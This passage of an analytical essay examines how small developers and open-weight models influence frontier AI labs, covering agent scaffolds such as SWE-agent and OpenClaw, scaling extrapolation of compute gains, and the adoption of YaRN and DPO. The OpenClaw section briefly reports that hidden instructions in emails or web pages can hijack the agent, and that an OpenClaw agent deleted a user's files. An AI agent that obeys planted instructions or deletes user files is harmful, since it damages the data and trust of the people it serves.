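The two studies include nearly the same experiment on an old model and a new one. In 2024, removing SWE-agent's edit command cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 18% to 10.3%, a loss of more than two-fifths. In 2026, Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, and Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. Forty-five tasks are too few to reveal a small loss, but a loss proportionally as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would have been about 15 tasks.

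Replacing Claude Code with a release from a year earlier made little difference. SWE-agent's developers have since built mini-SWE-agent, which omits the special commands the original relied on.

One explanation is that developers have trained the useful behaviour into the weights. A developer can run its model in a scaffold on thousands of tasks with automatic tests, then use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make the successful patterns more likely. A model that has learned to edit files cleanly from a command line no longer needs a special edit command, so its developer no longer needs the outsider's software. This probably accounts for much of the change, but general improvement in the models would have the same effect, and closed developers don't publish enough to show how much each contributed. There is also no documented link between SWE-agent and the training of any particular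 frontier model.

Experiments cited by Liu and Han provide direct evidence that training can teach a model habits specific to one scaffold. Models fine-tuned on runs from a single scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another.

Scaffolds still help when they make up for a model's weakness. In another study that Liu and Han cite, better management of the record nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens at a time. But such a scaffold loses its value once developers fix the weakness. Scaffolds can also give a model new uses, which these coding tests don't measure.

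### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free program that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It passes the instructions to a language model and carries out the model's commands, which may involve the user's files, email or calendar. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, began it alone. Willison (2026) dates the first saved change to November 25, 2025. The program was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026, until Anthropic complained that the name was too close to Claude. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later.

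Less than three months after that first change, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 GitHub stars, which are roughly bookmarks. Steinberger said he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, according to Fortune (2026). Even if he had lost $10,000 a month from the beginning, the total would be less than $30,000.

On February 15, 2026, Steinberger announced on X that he was joining OpenAI (Gizmodo 2026 reproduces the post; some accounts give February 14). He wrote on his blog that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", which would require access to the newest models and more work on safety. He did not want to run another company. OpenAI hired him, and OpenClaw went to a nonprofit foundation, though some reports wrongly said that OpenAI had acquired the project.

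Other companies responded within weeks. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that in mid-March Nvidia introduced NemoClaw, a package meant to make OpenClaw safer, and Anthropic released Dispatch, which lets people give its desktop agent tasks from a phone. Anthropic also added Channels, which passes messages from Telegram, Discord or iMessage to a running Claude Code session. The timing suggests imitation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, came closest to confirming it. *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw* (Jones, April 3, 2026) reports that he agreed customers were asking for an Anthropic version of OpenClaw and described Dispatch in terms of "the features that people found useful".

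The evidence that OpenClaw influenced Meta is much stronger. Soon after Meta launched Muse on September 8, users noticed that it shared some system files with OpenClaw, including one called SOUL.md that sets out the agent's personality and limits. On September 22 Nat Friedman, a senior executive in Meta's AI division, wrote that his team had built Muse from scratch but it was "definitely inspired by OpenClaw". He also defended using the same file names and contents, saying Steinberger had got them "exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report. Muse had more than 500,000 users in its first week.

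This is outcome (a), the adoption of an outside method, and a named executive confirmed it, which did not happen with the cheap training projects. OpenClaw clearly came first, by more than nine months. It is harder to say what Meta would have done without OpenClaw, but Axios described Muse as long planned, so Meta would probably have released some personal agent anyway. OpenClaw seems to have influenced the agent's design more than Meta's decision to build one.

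In an AFP interview summarised by Claw Times (2026), Steinberger said a large company could not have made OpenClaw because its internal reviewers would have stopped it. He may well be right, though that is partly a criticism of OpenClaw. The program needs wide access to private accounts, and hidden instructions in an email or web page can hijack it. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted about an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac. A lone developer could release something useful early partly because nobody made him deal with these risks first.

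The project has continued even though public excitement about it has faded. By the summer of 2026 the foundation had its first full-time staff, and Steinberger still made the main technical decisions. OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major one, and reports that Microsoft built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's code. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) notes that public interest had fallen well below its March peak by the time version 2.0 came out on August 30. The new version is aimed more at companies.

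At OpenAI, Steinberger leads a team called Claw Labs. In October he said he had spent $10 million on tokens in a month (Cawley, 2026, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*). That is a thousand times his monthly loss when he worked alone. A sceptic could fairly say that he needed very little money to start a trend but wanted a frontier developer's resources to take it further.

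### What open weights add

Neither SWE-agent nor OpenClaw required an open-weight model. SWE-agent's main results came from GPT-4 Turbo, and many OpenClaw users ran it on Claude. OpenClaw is therefore good evidence that a person without much capital can influence large developers, but weak evidence that open weights make this possible.

Open weights protect a scaffold's users from changes in a model provider's terms. Many people ran the OpenClaw scaffold through ordinary Claude subscriptions, which cost far less than paying by the token. Anthropic stopped this on April 4, 2026, and some users faced bills up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that its writer's own use would cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

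Anthropic had a reason, since it was short of computing capacity and agents use far more of it than people typing questions. But its rules kept changing. On May 14, Axios reported in *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools. On June 15, Anthropic paused that plan and left outside apps drawing on the normal subscription limits, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). A team budgeting for a product would have had to revise its cost estimates three times in ten weeks.

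A team can switch to another closed model, and OpenAI was offering new business customers two months of free use of Codex, its coding agent. But the team would still be exposed to changes by the new provider. If it runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, it can keep the same model at a predictable cost for as long as it likes. NemoClaw makes this fairly easy by installing OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open Nemotron models. However, open models trail closed ones in quality, especially on the long tasks that many people want agents to do.

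Open weights also let a team develop the model and the scaffold together, as Cursor does. If the model keeps misusing a tool, the team can change the tool or train the model on successful runs. But as the 29-point loss suggests, a model trained closely around one scaffold may do badly in any other, so a team that later replaces its scaffold may have to pay for the training again.

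## Checking whether a small-scale result holds at frontier scale

Before a frontier developer adopts an outsider's method, it will want to know how the benefit changes with model size. Small teams usually can't afford to test this at frontier scale, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models. The evidence on how reliable such extrapolation is comes almost entirely from pretraining, and it is mixed.

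### Measuring a gain in compute

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computing needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as something that can vary with scale. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new method needs

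C ÷ f(C)

and f(C) is the gain. If f is 2 when C is 10^20, the new method gets there with 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

In pretraining, the loss tends to fall along a power law as computing grows. Suppose the old method's loss is E + aC^(−α) and the new method's is E + bC^(−β), where E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

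If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain grows with scale. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks, and beyond some size the new method is worse than the old one. A team that has compared two methods at only one size can't tell which case applies.

### Many useful methods were cheap to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence for small actors. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors, leaving out even famous methods if the developers hadn't used them. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware.

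The table gives some of his figures and what the same computing would cost today, assuming the card speed and $2 hourly rent used in earlier estimates.

| Innovation | FLOP | Cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9.0 × 10^18 | $13 |
| AdamW (a rule for updating parameters) | 1.8 × 10^19 | $24 |
| Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) | 4.0 × 10^19 | $56 |
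| RMSNorm (keeps a network's internal values in a stable range) | 1.4 × 10^20 | $190 |
| FlashAttention (speeds up part of the Transformer) | 6.2 × 10^20 | $860 |

About half of the 36 would have been possible with at most eight H100 cards. Eight cards cost $16 an hour at the same rate, or about $140,000 for a year. This may overstate the hardware needed, because a team with slower hardware can run it for longer.

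Nine of the innovations took almost no computing. Most were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and because the results are mathematically identical, nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a way of splitting a model's training across many GPUs, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, which a small team could rent for $100 an hour.

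Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours strict limits on AI development. He concluded that governments probably couldn't slow algorithmic progress just by capping computing power. His conclusion is a little more believable because it is inconvenient for his employer.

But the cost of new methods is rising quickly. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of computing, that amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the real cost roughly doubled annually. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, 10^24 FLOP costs $1.4 million at today's prices and would take 1,000 H100s a month. A well-funded nonprofit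 could pay for that once, but it probably couldn't afford many failed attempts.

Barnett's figures leave out the cost of failed experiments, because papers report the ones that worked and he had no way to count the rest. If a team tries 20 ideas for every one it publishes, and each costs as much as the successful one, the Transformer's $56 becomes more than $1,100, which is still cheap, but the 2028 figure becomes $28 million. He also counted only the paper that introduced each method, not the later work that confirmed it on larger models. His catalogue covers neither closed models nor post-training.

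Low computing use also doesn't mean that a small actor did the work. The Transformer came from Google, whose researchers could draw on a great deal of other work and on more computing if they needed it. Barnett's data show that a lack of hardware wouldn't have stopped outsiders from finding many of these methods.

### Why the gain can grow with scale

Half of the innovations may also account for much less than half of the progress. Barnett counted the innovations but didn't measure how much each one helped. Gundlach's team at MIT set out to measure that.

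Their main example compares a modern Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The team trained both kinds of model at several sizes and fitted a curve to each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, which is harder.

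Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.093 for their Transformer, which is enough to work out roughly what each design needed.

| | Loss of 5.3 | Loss of 4.4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP | 27 times |
| LSTM | 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP | 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP | 100 times |
| Gain, f(C) | 7.9 | 29 | 3.7 times |

The implied exponent for the LSTM is about 0.067. Putting that into the formula above makes the gain proportional to C^0.28, so the gain grows by a factor of 3.7 for every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Both losses come from very weak models. At a loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5%, and at 4.4 it gives 1.2%. Extrapolating the curves to the larger budgets of 2017, Gundlach's team estimated a gain of about 77. There were two earlier estimates at roughly that scale, one of 60 and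 one of 20 to 50.

The second innovation whose value grew with scale was a new way to divide computing between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, advised using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

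Kaplan's team made one of the best-known mistakes in the field partly because it extrapolated from experiments on small models. At the sizes it tested, its recipe and DeepMind's perform about equally well, and DeepMind's does better only at larger ones. The team was neither careless nor short of money. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to correct the mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain over an LSTM at the computing budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They arrived at 3,360 times, which is roughly the product of three factors: 352 from the switch to Transformers, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else they included. Because gains multiply, they calculated shares using logarithms:

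ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) = 0.88

This produced their widely quoted finding that two innovations account for 88% of progress. Without those two, only the factor of 2.6 would remain.

The 88% is much less certain than the 7.9 or the 29. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the gap between the two exponents is changed by 25% in either direction. The team warns that better settings might have helped the LSTM, since few people have tried to tune one at large scale. They also assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022 and Chinchilla's afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether this is true. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate of 22,000, which better data or innovations they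 didn't count might explain.

Sceptics can fairly conclude from this that the decade's algorithmic progress was worth far more to large developers, who could afford to scale up. A team training with 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over ten years, less than the 32-fold it would have gained from better hardware under Moore's law.

In the same experiments, most of the individual changes that Gundlach's group tested, such as different activation functions, normalisation and optimizers, gave less than a twofold gain. Their combined gain was about the same at every size tested. A small team that carefully tests changes like these on a small model should therefore get a roughly correct estimate of the gain at larger scale, even when that gain is as small as 1.3-fold.

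Such gains also overlap. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but the combined changes gave only 7.9. So a team that measures its method against an old recipe will probably overstate how much it would add to a current one.

Even a gain that grows with scale can be visible early. The Transformer was already 7.9 times more efficient on models too weak to be useful, and its inventors' experiments would cost $56 today. Small teams will miss the methods that start with almost no advantage. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Few small teams could distinguish a 1.1-fold gain from noise, and fewer would keep working on it. Some methods may even do harm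 at small scale and help only at larger scale, so a small team would have good evidence for abandoning them.

### How much of the frontier is compute

Another approach is to study finished models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, into four parts: training compute, progress shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to that model.

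They measured performance in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the score after correcting for guesses. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. The best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, or 3.7 tenfold steps, which adds 2.9 to the log-odds (3.7 × 0.79). On this calculation, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta another 0.3, but GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its date. By the same method, compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is where the headline range of 80% to 90% comes from.

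Compute matters much less further from the frontier, explaining only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score of about 15% fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes post-training, estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Over two years, that compounds to a factor of 256 to 3,600, which is between the two MIT estimates.

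Some of this efficiency comes from larger models that had already been trained. The major developers' 50-fold drop ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The computing attributed to Minitron appears to exclude the larger model's pretraining. Small actors can use the same method with open-weight models, but it helps them approach an existing capability with less computing, not advance the frontier.

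For their frontier result, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of training compute for some closed models, including GPT-4.5, because developers rarely publish the figures. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated amount, the contribution from computing would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, with everything else unchanged. That would still be most of the improvement. The team also repeated the analysis without the doubtful estimates, and computing remained the largest factor. This study and Gundlach's are not fully independent, because Neil Thompson of MIT co-wrote both.

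A bigger limitation, as of late 2026, is that the data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1. When the team added ten reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on computing power.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, described more recent progress very differently. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run.

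Kaplan also published figures that show how much models can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5, but scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the index scores come from different test configurations, so small differences between companies mean little, but a 12-point difference between two OpenAI models is harder to dismiss. The MIT study misses this difference because GPT-4.5 is the top model in its data and o3 isn't included.

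Kaplan's statement warrants caution because "most" Claude models may not include the largest, as a commenter pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the announcement. Anthropic also wants US lawmakers to lower the training threshold at which safety rules apply from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and evidence that strong models fall below the present threshold helps its case. But Anthropic knows how much computing it used, whereas the outside figures are only estimates. Most likely, computing explained most of the gap between the best models of 2023 and early 2025, and has explained less since developers turned to reinforcement learning and better pretraining methods.

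### Labs buy algorithmic progress with experiments

Developers with data centres have a large advantage in finding better methods. Even if better methods drive progress, as Kaplan's account holds, small actors with good ideas may therefore benefit less than that account first suggests.

In the same statement, Kaplan called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that developers still need huge amounts of it for experiments and generating training data. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this. At $2 a card-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.6% of the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026. Serving customers takes up much of the rest, but what remains could still fund many experiments.

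Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the two inputs depend on each other. Researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing is useless without ideas to test. He uses a simple formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a lab and a university group have the same number of equally good researchers, but the lab has a thousand times as much compute for experiments. The lab would make 1,000^0.45, or about 22 times, as much progress. To make up for this with people alone, the university would need about 285 times as many researchers. In reality the lab has more of both, and if it also had ten times the labour, it would make about 80 times as much progress.

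The exponents are assumptions. If the exponent on computing were 0.3, a thousandfold advantage in computing would yield 8 times the progress, and at 0.6 it would yield 63 times. The formula also assumes that enough small experiments can replace a large one. They can't for a method like the mixture of experts in Davidson's example, which shows almost nothing below a certain scale, so in such cases the formula overestimates the university's progress.

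But the formula also implies that small groups use their computing more efficiently. The university makes 1/22 of the lab's progress with 1/1,000 of the computing, so it makes about 45 times as much progress per card-hour. One useful method that the lab hasn't already found would be enough for the university to influence the lab, though Lambert's point about small wins suggests that such methods are hard to find.

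Secrecy can also keep progress inside the labs from reaching anyone else. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A small team may therefore spend a year perfecting a method and never learn that three labs already use it.

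### Testing a result at several sizes

A small team that can't test a pretraining method at 10^26 FLOP can still measure whether the gain grows, holds or shrinks over the range it can afford. It needs training runs of at least three sizes, because a straight line fits any two points and only a third can show that the line is wrong.

1. Choose three or more model sizes, each taking about ten times as much computing as the last.
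2. Train the old and new methods at every size, and tune the learning rate separately for each method and size.
3. Repeat each run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Fit a curve to the old method's results, and read off how much computing it would need to match the new method at each size.
5. Divide that by the computing the new method used. The result is the gain at that size.

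A new method should be compared with the best current recipe, because gains from different improvements overlap. Tuning that baseline well matters just as much as choosing it. Gundlach's team found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using SGD, an older optimizer, with large batches, but other researchers have shown that with the right settings SGD comes close to its modern replacement. A team that tunes only its own method can easily publish a gain that really comes from the baseline's badly chosen learning rate.

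At 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the Chinchilla ratio, a run takes 120 × parameters² FLOP. Testing two methods at three learning rates, with three seeds each, takes 18 runs at each model size.

| Parameters | FLOP per run | Cost per run | 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | $1.70 | $30 |
| 300 million | 1.1 × 10^19 | $15 | $270 |
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | $167 | $3,000 |

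The whole test costs about $3,300, nearly all of it at the largest size. Here are invented results for three different methods:

| Method | 100 million | 300 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

A team that tested only the middle size would think the methods equally good. A team that tested only the smallest would choose C, which is likely to be worse than using no method at the next size up. B is the most interesting to a frontier developer, even though it looks weakest at the smallest size.

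The test reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A run of 10^26 FLOP is nearly six tenfold steps in compute beyond the largest model in the table. Suppose the team can establish only that A's gain rises or falls by no more than 10% with each step. After six more steps, the gain could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.7, so the team still wouldn't know whether the method helps at the frontier. A frontier developer could find out by running its own test at a few larger sizes, and a clear trend over the first three sizes gives it a reason to do so.

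Post-training results are easier to check at large scale, because with open weights someone else has already paid to train the large models. A team can try a fine-tuning method on several sizes from one family, as Oh and Gobet did with their models of human choices, and then on a much larger model. Even a run on Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a few hundred dollars on Tinker. The team can express the gain as the number of examples the old method would need to match the new one. It should also check scores on real tasks, since Kaplan's figures show that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

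Comparisons between families are harder to interpret, because Qwen and Kimi differ in pretraining data and post-training as well as size. The random-reward experiments showed how badly a result from one family can mislead. But a method that works on several Qwen models and again on K3.1 Pro has passed a test close to the public frontier, for less than the price of a laptop. It could still fail on a closed model whose post-training already has the same effect.

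## Getting a method or a benchmark adopted by frontier developers

A method can pass every test a small team can afford and still change nothing at a large developer. Finding out whether a developer took it up means following a trail of dated documents:

1. Find the first public statement of the idea. It may be a forum post or a piece of code that came months before the paper.
2. Note which model the inventors used and what their computing cost. This shows whether they really worked on a small budget, and whether they needed open weights.
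3. Find the first developer document that names the method, and compare its settings with the original ones.
4. Look for an earlier equivalent inside a large company. If there was one, the outsiders may have changed only the timing or the details.

The adoption of three training methods is well documented. YaRN lets a model read longer texts, DPO trains a model on people's preferences between answers, and Muon is a rule for updating parameters.

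| Method | First paper or post | What the inventors trained | Early use by a large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | August 2023 | Open-weight Llama models, for $256 to $768 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 8 months |
| DPO | May 2023 | Open-weight models of up to 6 billion parameters | Mistral's Mixtral, December 2023 | 7 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Small models, from scratch | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 months |

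### How YaRN stretches a model's context

A model's context window is the longest text it can process at once. Llama 2 was trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and its output becomes incoherent on anything much longer because of how it represents the order of tokens.

For each token, the model computes a query vector and a key vector. The larger the dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key, the more the earlier token affects what comes next. Llama builds position into these vectors with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each vector into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as a point on a plane, and rotate it. For the token at position m, pair d turns by the angle

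m × θ, where θ = 10,000^(−2d/D)

D is the length of the vector. In Llama it is 128, so there are 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63. Because queries and keys rotate the same way, their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are, not on where they sit in the text.

The 64 pairs rotate at different speeds. The fastest makes a full turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest every 54,400. Within 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns only 27 degrees, and 18 pairs never complete a turn. In a longer text, these slow pairs reach angles that never came up in training.

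The simplest repair is position interpolation, which divides every position by s, the new length over the old one. To reach 65,536 tokens, s is 16, and every angle stays within the range the model has seen. But this also shrinks the differences in angle between neighbouring tokens. The fastest-changing angle used to differ by 57 degrees from one token to the next and now differs by 3.6, so the model has trouble telling which of two nearby words came first.

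Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, treat the hands differently according to r, the number of turns each makes within the original window. For Llama, they leave a hand alone if r is above 32 and slow it by the full factor s if r is below 1. In between, they blend the two:

θ′ = (1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ, where γ = (r − 1) ÷ 31

This is what happens to three of the hands when s is 16:

| Pair | Tokens per turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens (r) | γ | Tokens per turn afterwards |
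|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 1 | 6.3 |
| d = 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 0.18 | 2,740 |
| d = 63 | 54,400 | 0.08 | 0 | 870,000 |

Of the 64 rotary embedding pairs, 21 keep their rotation speed, 25 are partly slowed and 18 are slowed by the full scaling factor. The model can still tell nearby words apart, and the slow pairs stay within the range of angles seen in training.

YaRN also sharpens the model's attention, which otherwise spreads too thinly over a long text. It multiplies every dot product by (0.1 ln s + 1)², or 1.63 when s is 16. Peng and colleagues found this formula by trying many values on LLaMA models of four sizes and keeping the values with which the models predicted text best, which they could not have done with a closed model.

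### From Reddit to DeepSeek and OpenAI

The method grew out of posts by hobbyists in the summer of 2023, a few months after LLaMA leaked. kaiokendev described position interpolation while training a model for fun. On a Reddit forum for people running Llama at home, bloc97 then proposed slowing the low-frequency rotations in the model's position encoding more than the high-frequency ones, and emozilla suggested adjusting the scaling factor as a text grows. The blending rule first appeared in a code change on GitHub. An early version of the paper lists Reddit names beside real ones, showing that bloc97 is Bowen Peng and emozilla is Jeffrey Quesnelle. By then both were at Nous Research, a young company, and their co-authors included a mathematician at the University of Geneva.

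Extending Llama 2 7B's context window to 64,000 tokens took 256 A100 GPU-hours, or $512 at $2 an hour. Extending it further to 128,000 took another 128 GPU-hours. Meta spent 6,400 GPU-hours on a similar extension for Code Llama and 64,000 on another model, though it also used far more text and had broader aims.

In a test on only ten documents, the extended model's predictions kept improving up to 131,072 tokens, twice the length of any text in its extra training. The YaRN paper concluded that the method had "no downsides" compared with position interpolation, which its results mostly support, but the extended models scored lower than the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. LLaMA 7B fell from 35.7 to 30.0 after a sixteenfold extension with YaRN, and to 25.9, about what guessing would score, with position interpolation. With YaRN, Llama 2 7B lost only 1.3 points.

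DeepSeek's papers document its use of YaRN. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) names the method and reports the same settings as DeepSeek-V2, released that May. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the same procedure, with thresholds of 1 and 32 and the 0.1 ln s + 1 formula. Peng's team had recommended the same values for Llama, so it is very unlikely that DeepSeek developed its method independently. DeepSeek then trained in two stages on about 126 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.7 billion used to extend Llama 2 to a 64,000-token context.

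Moonshot used YaRN for Kimi K2 in July 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits YaRN with extending the models' context to 131,072 tokens. OLMo 3 also has YaRN built in, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), whose own method extends YaRN.

A team at Meta published position interpolation at about the same time as kaiokendev. Peng and colleagues also count Code Llama as an adopter of bloc97's Reddit idea, because Meta slowed the rotations by raising the 10,000 in the formula to a million. Meta called this "adjusted base frequency" and may well have thought of it independently. The code Meta later released for Llama 3.1 doesn't mention YaRN, but it contains the same blending rule, with an upper threshold of 4 instead of 32.

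So large developers would have had long-context models anyway. The hobbyists supplied a cheaper way to extend context that did less damage to the model, and at least three major developers chose it over the alternatives. This is a clear case of outcome (a), uptake of an outside method, and it would not have happened without downloadable weights.

### DPO, and what replaced it

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023. Before then, developers usually trained a model on human preferences by collecting pairs of answers with the better one marked, training a separate reward model to predict those choices, and then running reinforcement learning against that model. DPO uses the same pairs but needs only ordinary fine-tuning.

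For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y₁|x) ÷ π₀(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x) ÷ π₀(y₂|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model.

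At the start the two copies give each answer the same probability, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training multiplies the probability of the preferred answer by e² and that of the rejected one by e^(−3), the bracket becomes 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.47.

The reward model disappears because of a piece of algebra. The older method looks for the model that earns the most reward r without drifting too far from π₀, and the best possible solution is

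π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z(x). A standard model of choice, named after Bradley and Terry, puts the chance that a person prefers y₁ at σ(r₁ − r₂). Z(x) is hopeless to compute, but it is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss.

The Stanford team tested DPO on open models such as GPT-J and Pythia, partly with conversations that Anthropic had published. In December 2023, Mistral said it had used DPO in training Mixtral, and Meta later used it on Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion parameters. Meta reported choosing DPO over PPO because it needed less computing and did better at following instructions. Meta also modified the method, for instance by adding a term that keeps the preferred answers from becoming less likely. Plain DPO allows that to happen as long as the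 likelihood of the rejected answers falls faster.

Twelve days before the DPO paper, Google researchers published SLiC-HF, which also trained directly on preference pairs but used a different loss. Developers would therefore probably have dropped the separate reward model fairly soon without Stanford's work, though perhaps for a less convenient method.

DPO has since become less important. For V4, DeepSeek (2026) used fine-tuning and then GRPO to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. It then merged the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes its own answers and is trained to bring its token probabilities closer to the specialists'. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning, and the model compared pairs of its own outputs on tasks without a checkable answer. OpenAI discloses only that gpt-oss went through reinforcement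 learning similar to o3's. None of these accounts includes DPO. However, OLMo 3 still has a DPO stage, and in December 2024 OpenAI began offering DPO to customers who fine-tune its models.

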